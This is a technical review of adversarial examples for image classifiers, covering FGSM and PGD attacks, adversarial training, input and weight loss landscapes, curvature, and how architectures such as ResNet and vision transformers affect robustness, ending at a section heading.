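# Adversarial robustness and the loss landscapes of different neural network architectures

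## Adversarial examples and the two loss landscapes

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that scale the signals passing between its layers, to lower a number called the *loss*. The loss is small when the network puts high probability on the right class and large when it does not. A trained network can be very accurate on new images and still misclassify copies of them with changes too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples and the changes adversarial perturbations.

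The smallest change that fools the network depends on how steeply the loss rises near the image and whether the rise gets steeper further out. The network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the operations inside them, may influence both. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the geometry of adversarial examples, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) expect much of it to carry over to text or tabular data, but only where distances between inputs have a comparable meaning.

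### Perturbations, budgets and robust accuracy

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$ the loss. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to $x$ that an attacker chooses to raise the loss or change the network's answer. Its size, measured by a norm, can be at most the *budget* $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

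A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, each value may change by at most about 0.031, or eight of the 256 brightness levels. A budget needs to be stated with its norm because the same perturbation has a different size in each norm. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of size about 1.74 in the $\ell_2$ norm and about 96 in the $\ell_1$ norm.

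Random noise is a poor attack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that it takes noise of very large variance to fool most networks, whereas for virtually any image an attacker can find some small perturbation that does. Robustness to adversarial perturbations is therefore a worst-case quantity. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack within the budget:

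$$\rho_\epsilon = \Pr\left[f_\theta(x + \delta^*) = y\right], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the class the network picks. Finding the true maximum is intractable in general, because the loss is an irregular function of thousands of pixel values. An actual attack settles for an approximation and can miss a damaging perturbation that exists, so the robust accuracy it yields is an upper bound on the true value. Verification methods work from the other side and prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, but they are expensive and usually apply only to particular kinds of network.

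### From one gradient step to adversarial training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)\right).$$

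If the loss were exactly linear near $x$, no other perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ would raise it more than the FGSM step. The increase would be $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, which sums over all pixel values, so many small slopes can add up to a large change. Suppose each of the 3,072 gradient entries has size 0.01. Moving one pixel value by 8/255 then raises the loss by about 0.0003, while moving all of them raises it by about 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks are "too linear" to resist such perturbations, and they took the success of this simple method as evidence. In one of their tests, a maxout network, an early design whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples with an average confidence of 97.6%.

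Real networks are only roughly linear, so a single long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated FGSM as a one-step attempt at the maximisation above and repeated it with shorter steps. The result is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t, y; \theta)\right)\right).$$

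Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ projects the image back into the allowed region around the clean $x$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. The attack recomputes the gradient at each new point $x^t$ and can start from $x$ or from a random point within the budget. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from $x$ is equivalent to FGSM. With $\alpha = 2/255$ and a budget of 8/255, four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the region, and further steps are useful only because the gradient changes direction along the way.

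The same attack supplies the standard defence. Adversarial training replaces each training image by a perturbed one, recomputed at every step against the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which a few steps of PGD approximate in practice. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produced. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports figures for both kinds of training on the same network, a ResNet18, with CIFAR-10 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

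| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.57 hours |
| Adversarial (10-step PGD) | 81.53% | 52.99% | 52.30% | 51.82% | 48.33% | 2.34 hours |

Under attack, the network with standard training classifies none of the test images correctly. Adversarial training raises this to about half, but it lowers clean accuracy by 13 points and takes about four times as much computing time. The second row also shows why accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The network is the same throughout the row, but its measured robust accuracy falls from 52.99% to 48.33% under a stronger attack. AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the table, is a standard ensemble of four attacks.

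### Loss around an input, loss around the weights

The two halves of the training formula search over different things, and each search has its own surface. The *input landscape* is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed:

$$\ell_x(\delta) = \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}.$$

There is one such surface for every image, and an attacker climbs it. The *weight landscape* is the average loss as a function of the weights, with the data held fixed:

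$$G(\theta') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta'), \qquad (x_i, y_i) \text{ fixed}.$$

Training descends the weight landscape. This landscape also has an attacked version, in which each example's loss is replaced by its maximum over perturbations of $x_i$, with the attack rerun for every setting $\theta'$ of the weights. Below, we call the weight landscape "sharp" where the loss rises fast when the weights move slightly, and "flat" where it rises slowly. We describe the input landscape by its slope and curvature.

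Flatness in weight space and robustness to input changes are nearly the same property in a linear model. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) start from this case in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. If a model depends only on the product $wx$, scaling part of the input has the same effect as scaling the weight, since $w(x + \delta x) = (w + \delta w)x$. A model whose loss barely changes when its weights change by 1% is then equally insensitive to a 1% change in its input. In a deep network, this identity holds only up to the first nonlinearity. Later layers receive a distorted version of the input change, and the weight change that would reproduce it differs from image to image, whereas the weight landscape averages over all images. Under added assumptions, Walter and colleagues still show that flatness in weight space gives robustness, but only near the points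 where the flatness is measured.

A second argument is more damaging because it needs no approximation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) considers networks built with ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the network's function exactly the same, so every input landscape and the robust accuracy are also unchanged. But the curvature of the weight landscape rises a hundredfold along the second layer's weights and falls a hundredfold along the first layer's. A large enough factor can make the sharpest direction arbitrarily sharp. Raw sharpness therefore cannot determine robustness. Researchers have since designed sharpness measures that resist this rescaling, but these still describe how the loss changes with the weights,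 not with the inputs.

Adversarial training is designed to reduce how much the loss rises around each training image, but it can also sharpen the weight landscape. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a linear two-class model, the weight landscape sharpens in proportion to the size of the training perturbation. The proof describes an extreme case, because it assumes that every data point sits at its own minimum of the loss, which by the paper's formulas requires a perturbation as long as the data vector. In the paper's experiment on ResNet18, which is stronger evidence, larger training perturbations also went with a sharper weight landscape.

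By contrast, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the variants of adversarial training that reach higher robustness also reach flatter minima in the attacked weight landscape, using measures of flatness that resist rescaling. This is compatible with the result of Yamada and colleagues, who varied the size of the perturbation, because Stutz and colleagues compared different recipes for adversarial training. Among those recipes, flatness seems to track how well robustness carries over from training images to test images. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and it withstood their attack on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. They found that flatter weight landscapes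 were associated with smaller gaps between training and test robustness.

A small gap between training and test robustness does not guarantee high robustness. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest weight landscape but not the best test robustness, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that regularised networks often end in sharper minima, which can coincide with better robustness. Whether flatter networks are more or less robust seems to depend on which networks one compares, so a flat weight landscape alone is weak evidence that a design resists attack.

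### Slope, curvature and a small example

For the input landscape there is a standard local description. Expanding the loss to second order around an image gives

$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The change in loss is roughly gradient times delta plus half of delta times Hessian times delta. The size of $g$, the *input-gradient norm*, is the slope of the landscape. The eigenvalues of $H$ give its curvature along particular directions, and a large positive one means that the slope steepens quickly that way.

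A one-dimensional example shows why both terms matter. Two networks have a loss with slope 0.5 at some input, but the curvature there is 0 for the first network and 40 for the second.

| Perturbation | Rise from slope | Rise from curvature (second network only) | Total, first network | Total, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
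| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The two networks have equal slopes, but at a perturbation of 0.1 the second network's loss has risen five times as much as the first's. The slope term grows in proportion to the perturbation and the curvature term with its square, so comparing networks by slope is reliable for tiny perturbations but not for larger ones. In this example, the two terms are equal at a perturbation of 0.025. Curvature also lets an attacker raise the loss by moving in the opposite direction. Moving 0.1 that way lowers the first network's loss by 0.05 but raises the second's by 0.15.

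Keeping the curvature and dropping the slope is just as unsafe. Walter and colleagues derived a bound that uses flatness in the last layer's weights to give a guarantee about inputs. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, objects that the guarantee omits the slope. The counterexample is a two-class model whose input is a single number. Moving that number from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound allows. The slope at that point has a magnitude of about 0.23, which over a step of 0.01 accounts for almost the entire rise. The model is at the exact minimum of its average training loss, so the weight gradients of its three training examples average to zero, but each example still has a slope of its own, and an attacker perturbs one example at a time.

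In trained networks the curvature is very uneven. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe Hessians with mostly zero eigenvalues and a few large ones. A random perturbation in thousands of dimensions has almost no component along those few high-curvature directions, which helps explain why noise has so little effect, whereas an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies along them. They also reproduce measurements on a ResNet-18 whose curvature was much lower after adversarial training than after standard training. However, they caution that how easily an image can be attacked depends on its distance from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, and a curved boundary need not be close. In neural networks, the directions of high curvature happen to coincide with the vulnerable ones.

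The expansion needs care when the networks being compared use different nonlinearities. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, its outputs have no curvature, so any curvature in the loss comes from the final step that converts outputs into probabilities and scores them. The rest of the curvature is at the kinks between pieces, where a Hessian computed at a single point misses it. At a slightly coarser scale, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observe, such a network behaves much like a smooth function, and comparing gradients a short distance apart detects the curvature. A network with a smooth activation such as GELU or SiLU has its curvature spread out, where a pointwise Hessian can detect it. Two designs may therefore differ in measured curvature partly because of the measurement method.

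### The designs under comparison

Most networks in this literature are either convolutional neural networks (CNNs) or vision transformers. CNNs apply the same small filters at every position of the image. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate them by *attention*, which computes from the image how much information each patch should take from every other patch.

- VGG is a plain CNN, a stack of 16 or 19 layers of mostly 3-by-3 filters, each layer feeding only the next.
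- ResNet is a CNN with shortcut connections, which add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so that the block only has to learn a correction. The number in a name like ResNet-18 counts layers.
- WideResNet keeps the shortcuts and gives each layer many more filters. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, ten times as wide as the basic version.
- ConvNeXt is a later CNN that borrows from transformers, with larger filters, GELU in place of ReLU and a different normalisation of its signals.
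- ViT is the basic vision transformer, in which every patch attends to every other patch in every layer.
- Swin restricts attention to small windows, shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread, and merges patches as it goes deeper.
- PVTv2 also works on progressively coarser grids. It uses overlapping patches, shrinks the set of patches that each one attends to, and mixes in some convolution.

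These architectures differ in several respects at once, and published versions often differ in training as well. The difference in training is the more serious problem because training changes the geometry so much. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares two architectures, each trained both with and without adversarial perturbations. In its aggregate statistics on adversarial perturbations, the gap between the two kinds of training was much larger than the gap between the architectures, and even the settings of adversarial training had more effect than the choice of architecture. Its additional curvature analysis covered only ten images, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of architecture. Even so, comparing an adversarially trained ViT with a conventionally trained ResNet would measure the effect of training rather than architecture.

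The question about architecture then has two parts. The first is whether changing the design, with the data, perturbation budget, training attack and training schedule held fixed, changes the slope and curvature of the loss around inputs, or its sharpness around the weights. The second is whether true robust accuracy changes with it, or only the accuracy measured under attack. The two accuracies can differ because PGD follows gradients of the same loss surface being studied. Suppose two networks both withstand every perturbation within the budget on 45% of test images. On the first, PGD works well and the measured accuracy is 47%. On the second, the gradients are uninformative, a condition known as gradient masking, so the attack stalls and the measured accuracy is 60%. The second design would appear 13 points better even though both have the same true robust accuracy.

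## What theory says about design, flatness and robustness

For a classifier trained with the usual loss, an exact formula for the slope and curvature of the loss around an image separates the effect of how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in the pixels from the effect of how confident the network is in its answer. The architecture directly affects the response to the pixels. Confidence is much easier to change, since multiplying the outputs by a constant can raise it without moving the decision boundary.

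### Slope and curvature of the cross-entropy loss

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_c = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_c.$$

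Now write the label as a vector $y$, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Differentiating the loss with respect to logit $k$ gives $p_k - y_k$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is the rate at which logit $k$ changes with pixel value $i$. The chain rule then gives the slope:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J^\top (p - y).$$

Both $p$ and $J$ can change with the image, so differentiating again produces two terms:

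$$\nabla_x^2 \mathcal{L} = J^\top \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) J + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x^2 z_k.$$

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the gradient and the first of these curvature terms in its proofs. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the $K$ logits by $J\delta$. The first term's curvature along $\delta$ is the variance of those $K$ changes, weighted by the class probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero when all logits change by the same amount, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

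The slope and curvature of the loss at a clean image make confidence look more protective than it is, as a two-class example shows. Suppose a perturbation raises the wrong class's logit by 1 and leaves the other logit alone. If the network gives the right class a probability of 90%, the slope in this direction is 0.1, the curvature is 0.09, and the loss rises by about 0.159. If another network with the same Jacobian gives the right class 99.9%, the slope and curvature are both about 0.001 and the loss rises by only 0.0017, less than a ninetieth as much. But the logits are 2.2 apart in the first network and 6.9 apart in the second, so an attacker has to move them only about three times as far to change the second network's answer.

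Other things being equal, curvature makes a network easier to attack. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) treats the loss as exactly quadratic around the image and derives upper and lower bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation. Both bounds shrink as the curvature grows. In the earlier example of two networks with equal slopes, raising the loss by 0.25 takes a perturbation five times as large on the network without curvature as on the curved one. This comparison assumes that both networks change their answer after the same rise in loss, which is rarely true of real networks.

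### ReLU, smooth activations and attention

Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, $\nabla_x^2 z_k$ is zero, so only the first curvature term remains. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that, as a result, the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere and its rank is at most the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 3,072 input dimensions, so at most ten of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero, which fits the very uneven curvature that researchers measure in trained networks.

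The loss can still be non-convex. For example, the function $-\max(0, x)$ has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the kink, where its slope drops from 0 to $-1$. A perturbation of realistic size can cross many kinks, and the Jacobian jumps at each one. These jumps have the effect that the missing second term would otherwise have, and can bend the loss upward or downward.

With a smooth activation $\sigma$ the second term is present at every point. For a network with one hidden layer, in which hidden unit $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and contributes to logit $k$ with weight $a_{ki}$, the Hessian of a logit is

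$$\nabla_x^2 z_k = \sum_i a_{ki}\, \sigma''(w_i^\top x)\, w_i w_i^\top.$$

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues from this dependence on $\sigma''$ that activations with high curvature should lower robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows that $\sigma''$ also enters the weight Hessian. But a large $\sigma''$ at one point does not necessarily mean that the activation bends more overall. Softplus, a smoothed ReLU, goes from slope 0 to slope 1, as ReLU does. Tightening its bend raises the maximum of $\sigma''$ without limit, while the total change in slope stays at 1.

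Attention adds curvature even without an activation function. The weights it gives to the patches depend on the image, so its output multiplies one function of the pixels by another. The resulting term is multiplied by $p_k - y_k$, so it is small wherever the network is confidently right, but it can grow as an attack moves the probabilities away from the label.

Adversarial training might remove this source of curvature, at least in a simplified model. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses one attention layer followed by a fixed linear output, trained on artificial data in which one patch carries the class signal and the others carry noise. With small training perturbations, attention learns to favour the signal patch. Moderate perturbations, still no larger than the signal, cancel the updates that would distinguish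 signal from noise. The attention weights then stay close to uniform, and the model behaves like a linear one, whose logits have zero second derivative. The proof assumes very high-dimensional patches, a fixed number of patches and a favourable signal-to-noise ratio, so it is only weak evidence about full-size vision transformers.

### Image size and the slope at initialisation

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, across a wide class of architectures, the Jacobian at initialisation depends on the number of pixel values $d$ and hardly at all on the design.

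The argument starts from a single neuron connected to all $d$ pixel values of an image. Standard initialisation draws the weights at random with variance $1/d$, so that the neuron's output has about the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the output by about $\epsilon \times d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they did not allow for the weights getting smaller as their number grows. Going from 32-by-32 to 256-by-256 colour images multiplies $d$ by 64 and, by this argument, the effect of an attack by 8.

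The proof for deep networks uses the fact that the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise. The weights are random with mean zero, so when the sum is squared, the cross terms between different paths average to zero. The expected square of the derivative is therefore the number of paths times the average squared contribution of a path. He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to its neuron. Half of the ReLUs are inactive, so each layer multiplies this average by $1/n$.

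In a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 neurons, $1{,}000 \times 500$ paths lead from any one pixel value to a given logit. The average squared product of the weights along a path is $1/(3{,}072 \times 1{,}000 \times 500)$. Multiplying the two cancels the hidden layer sizes and leaves $1/3{,}072$. Adding neurons creates more paths but shrinks the average squared product in exact proportion. The same cancellation occurs with more layers, or with convolutions, with or without strides (filters that skip positions). The gradient of a logit has an expected squared $\ell_2$ norm of 1 in all these networks.

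The result depends on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | At initialisation | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Each ReLU is inactive half the time, independently of the weights | Good approximation | No guarantee |
| Weights have mean zero and variance $2/n$ | True by design | Fails |
| Weights are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron | True by design | Fails |
| Every pixel has the same pattern of paths to the output | Exact for fully connected networks, nearly exact for CNNs | Unchanged, because it depends only on the connections |

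The theorems do not cover residual networks such as ResNet, because shortcut connections have fixed rather than random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless expect the principles to extend to these networks. The theorems also do not cover attention, because they require the connections between ReLUs to be linear, with weights that do not depend on the input.

Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values by their mean, is an exception within the theory. Averaging over $a$ values uses fixed weights of $1/a$, smaller than the typical random weight of about $1/\sqrt{a}$, so each such layer reduces the logit gradients by a factor of $\sqrt{a}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this by training 20 six-layer CNNs per design, with three pooling steps, each over 2-by-2 groups. By the theorem, average pooling should give gradients eight times smaller than strided convolutions.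 The trained networks with average pooling were more robust at nearly the same accuracy, but by less than predicted, and training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at initialisation.

The dependence on image size persisted more strongly after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a CNN with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about the same strength.

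Enlarged images contain no new information, so a network could undo the enlargement by averaging the copied pixels, and adversarial training had roughly that effect. The study also tested genuine high-resolution images, using a 12-class dataset made from ImageNet photographs. Vulnerability after ordinary training again grew with image size, but adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the original 256-pixel images than on shrunken versions.

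The perturbation budget in the size experiments was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255, and slope alone is more likely to explain vulnerability when perturbations are this small. In a separate experiment with a budget of 0.5%, the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across several training methods. All the networks in that experiment shared one architecture, so the relation may not hold between architectures. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, which suggests that away from its training data a network partly returns to the slopes it had at initialisation.

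### Width, depth and the scale of the weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set out to resolve a disagreement about size. Some earlier theory held that wider networks are less robust, and other theory that robustness requires many parameters. The quantity they study, *perturbation stability*, is the average change in the logits, to first order, when the input moves to a random point within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon$:

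$$\mathscr{P}(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}\,\left\| J (x - \hat{x}) \right\|_2.$$

Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network. The average runs over images, random perturbations and random initial weights. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers, $m$ neurons per hidden layer and $K$ classes, they prove that, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\mathscr{P}(\epsilon)}{\epsilon} \lesssim \left( \sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{d}} \right) \gamma^{L-2}.$$

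The number $\gamma$ is 1 for He initialisation and about 0.71 for LeCun initialisation, an older scheme that gives the weights half the variance.

As the width grows, the first term rises and then falls. Taken at face value, the formula peaks at $m = L^3/2$, which is 32 neurons per layer for a 4-layer network and 500 for a 10-layer one. Beyond the peak the exponential dominates, and for very wide networks only $\sqrt{K/d}$ remains. Adding width therefore reduces robustness in networks narrower than the peak, improves it in wider ones, and eventually has little effect.

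This limit agrees with the path-counting result. If each logit has a gradient of length about 1, a random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ has a component of about $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ along that gradient, and combining $K$ logits gives $\epsilon\sqrt{K/d}$. An attacker can align the whole perturbation with the gradient and move a logit by about $\epsilon$, which for CIFAR-10 is about 55 times as far as random noise moves it. A network with a small $\mathscr{P}$ can therefore still be severely vulnerable to attack.

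The bound grows polynomially with depth under He initialisation but shrinks exponentially under LeCun initialisation. At initialisation, however, the two differ only in scale. The networks in this analysis have no biases, so dividing every weight by $\sqrt{2}$ turns a He-initialised network into a LeCun-initialised one. For a 10-layer ReLU network, this divides every logit and slope by 32 but leaves the predicted classes and the distances to the decision boundary unchanged. Zhu and colleagues note that the signal in a LeCun-initialised network loses half its energy at each layer, which makes deep versions hard to train.

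The bound assumes inputs of length 1 and "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their initial values. Very wide networks with the usual initialisations come close to this. In experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. The measured $\mathscr{P}$ rose and then fell with width at every depth. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation, so the predictions held in these trained networks. For training in which the weights move a lot, they prove only that width helps two-layer networks with very small initial weights early in training. Neither theorem applies to practical image classifiers, which are deep and have weights that move a lot.

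### From flat weights to a bound on the loss

The results so far concern slopes around the input. Walter and colleagues ask what flatness in the weight landscape implies about the input landscape. They divide a network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which is everything before the last layer, and last-layer weights $w$, so the logits are $w\phi(x)$.

Their first step rewrites a change to the input as a change to the weights. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ to $\xi$, at a distance of at most $\delta$. They assume that $\phi$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that features move at most $L$ times as far as the input does, and that the feature vector has length at least $r$. They can then write the new features as $\phi(\xi) = \phi(x) + \Delta A \phi(x)$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta \le L\delta/r$. The last layer is linear, so

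$$w\,\phi(\xi) = (w + \Delta\, wA)\,\phi(x).$$

The attacked image with the original weights gives the same logits as the clean image with perturbed weights. With $L = 10$, $r = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, changing the input is equivalent to changing the last-layer weights by at most 10%.

The second step computes how sharp the loss is around those weights. Their measure is *relative sharpness*, the squared norm of the weights times the trace of the loss Hessian with respect to them. For cross-entropy on a single image it has a closed form:

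$$\kappa(w) = \|w\|^2 \times \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j) \times \|\phi(x)\|^2.$$

Multiplying the features by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10 leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, which answers the simplest version of the rescaling objection to sharpness.

The middle factor measures uncertainty. With two classes it is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.18 at 90% confidence and about 0.002 at 99.9%. The matrix it comes from, $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, also appears in the first term of the input Hessian. There the Jacobian $J$ multiplies the matrix, while in the Hessian for the last-layer weights the features do. Relative sharpness does not measure how fast the features change with the pixels, so two architectures could have the same $\kappa$ and respond very differently to an attack.

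The Lipschitz constant brings that information back in the third step. Walter and colleagues expand the loss in powers of the weight perturbation and assume that the network is at a minimum, so that the first-order term drops out. For inputs of length at most 1, a network with $K$ classes and $m$ features then satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi) - \mathcal{L}(x) \le \frac{\delta^2}{2r^2} L^2 \kappa(w) + \frac{\delta^3}{24 r^3} K m L^6.$$

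Opazo's objection applies to the assumption, because the loss on individual images can still have a slope where the average loss is at a minimum. The second term does not depend on sharpness, so even a perfectly flat network gets a guarantee only very close to the image. For 10 classes, 512 features, $L = 10$ and $r = 1$, the bound still allows the loss to rise by about 213 at a distance of 0.01 when $\kappa$ is zero. It guarantees a rise below 1 only at distances below 0.0017. Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

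The second term also seems too small as printed. The weight perturbation has length $\Delta\|w\|$, so its third-order effect should grow with $\|w\|^3$, a factor the formula omits. Including this factor would shrink the guaranteed distance for networks with large last-layer weights.

Walter and colleagues justify measuring only the last layer by arguing that it determines the curvature profile of the whole network. In a network of ReLUs, convolutions and other linear layers, each layer passes curvature backwards but adds none, except at the ReLU kinks. If the Hessian with respect to the logits is zero, the Hessians of all earlier layers are therefore zero too. They note in a footnote that this does not hold for transformers, since attention can introduce curvature. The argument relies on ReLU's second derivative being zero away from the kink, so it should also fail for CNNs with smooth activations,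 such as ConvNeXt.

Even for ReLU networks, the last layer is a more reliable guide to the pattern of curvature than to its size. During an attack on WideResNet-28-4, relative sharpness rose and fell similarly in each of the last five layers, but it peaked in the tens in the last layer and at over a thousand four layers earlier.

### Flattening the loss by rescaling

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its last-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. Larger factors raise the network's confidence and flatten the loss. The table gives a worked example for a two-class image on which the original network is 99.9% confident. The last column combines the uncertainty factor with the growth in $\|w\|^2$, so it is proportional to relative sharpness.

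| Factor $s$ | Confidence | $2p(1-p)$ | $s^2 \times 2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.9% | 0.256 | 0.0160 |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 0.059 | 0.0149 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.0020 |
| 2.5 | 99.999997% | 0.00000006 | 0.0000004 |

Relative sharpness falls by a factor of about 40,000 between the first row and the last, but the predicted class stays the same. Multiplying all logits by a positive number does not change which one is largest, as long as the last layer has no biases or the biases are scaled too. The decision boundaries and the true robust accuracy therefore do not change either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the same point about rescaling all the weights of a network, which changes the loss under attack but not the classification.

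The measured losses matched the theory's prediction. Walter and colleagues attacked the original network with a weak $\ell_2$ version of PGD (25 steps, budget 0.025), and it still classified 90.33% of test images correctly. They then evaluated the rescaled networks on the same sequences of perturbed images. With large rescaling factors, the rise in loss was close to zero for most images. They found the same trend on WideResNet-28-4, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 (a CNN whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly), and on CIFAR-100.

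This protection is limited because rescaling can extend the flat region of the loss up to the decision boundary but cannot move the boundary. Along individual attack paths with a rescaling factor of 50, the loss stayed almost flat at first and then rose sharply. This happens because, when the logits are very large, the loss is close to zero while the correct class has the highest logit, and close to the gap between the two classes' logits once another class overtakes it. The sharp rise therefore begins essentially at the decision boundary.

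Under a stronger attack, standard $\ell_\infty$ PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 8/255, the original ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0%. Multiplying its last layer by 100 raised the measured robust accuracy to 93%, equal to its clean accuracy. Yet adversarial images made on the original network fooled the rescaled networks every time. The higher measured accuracy was due to gradient masking, because the input gradient $J^\top(p - y)$ had become too small for PGD to follow.

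### Flat regions of confident error

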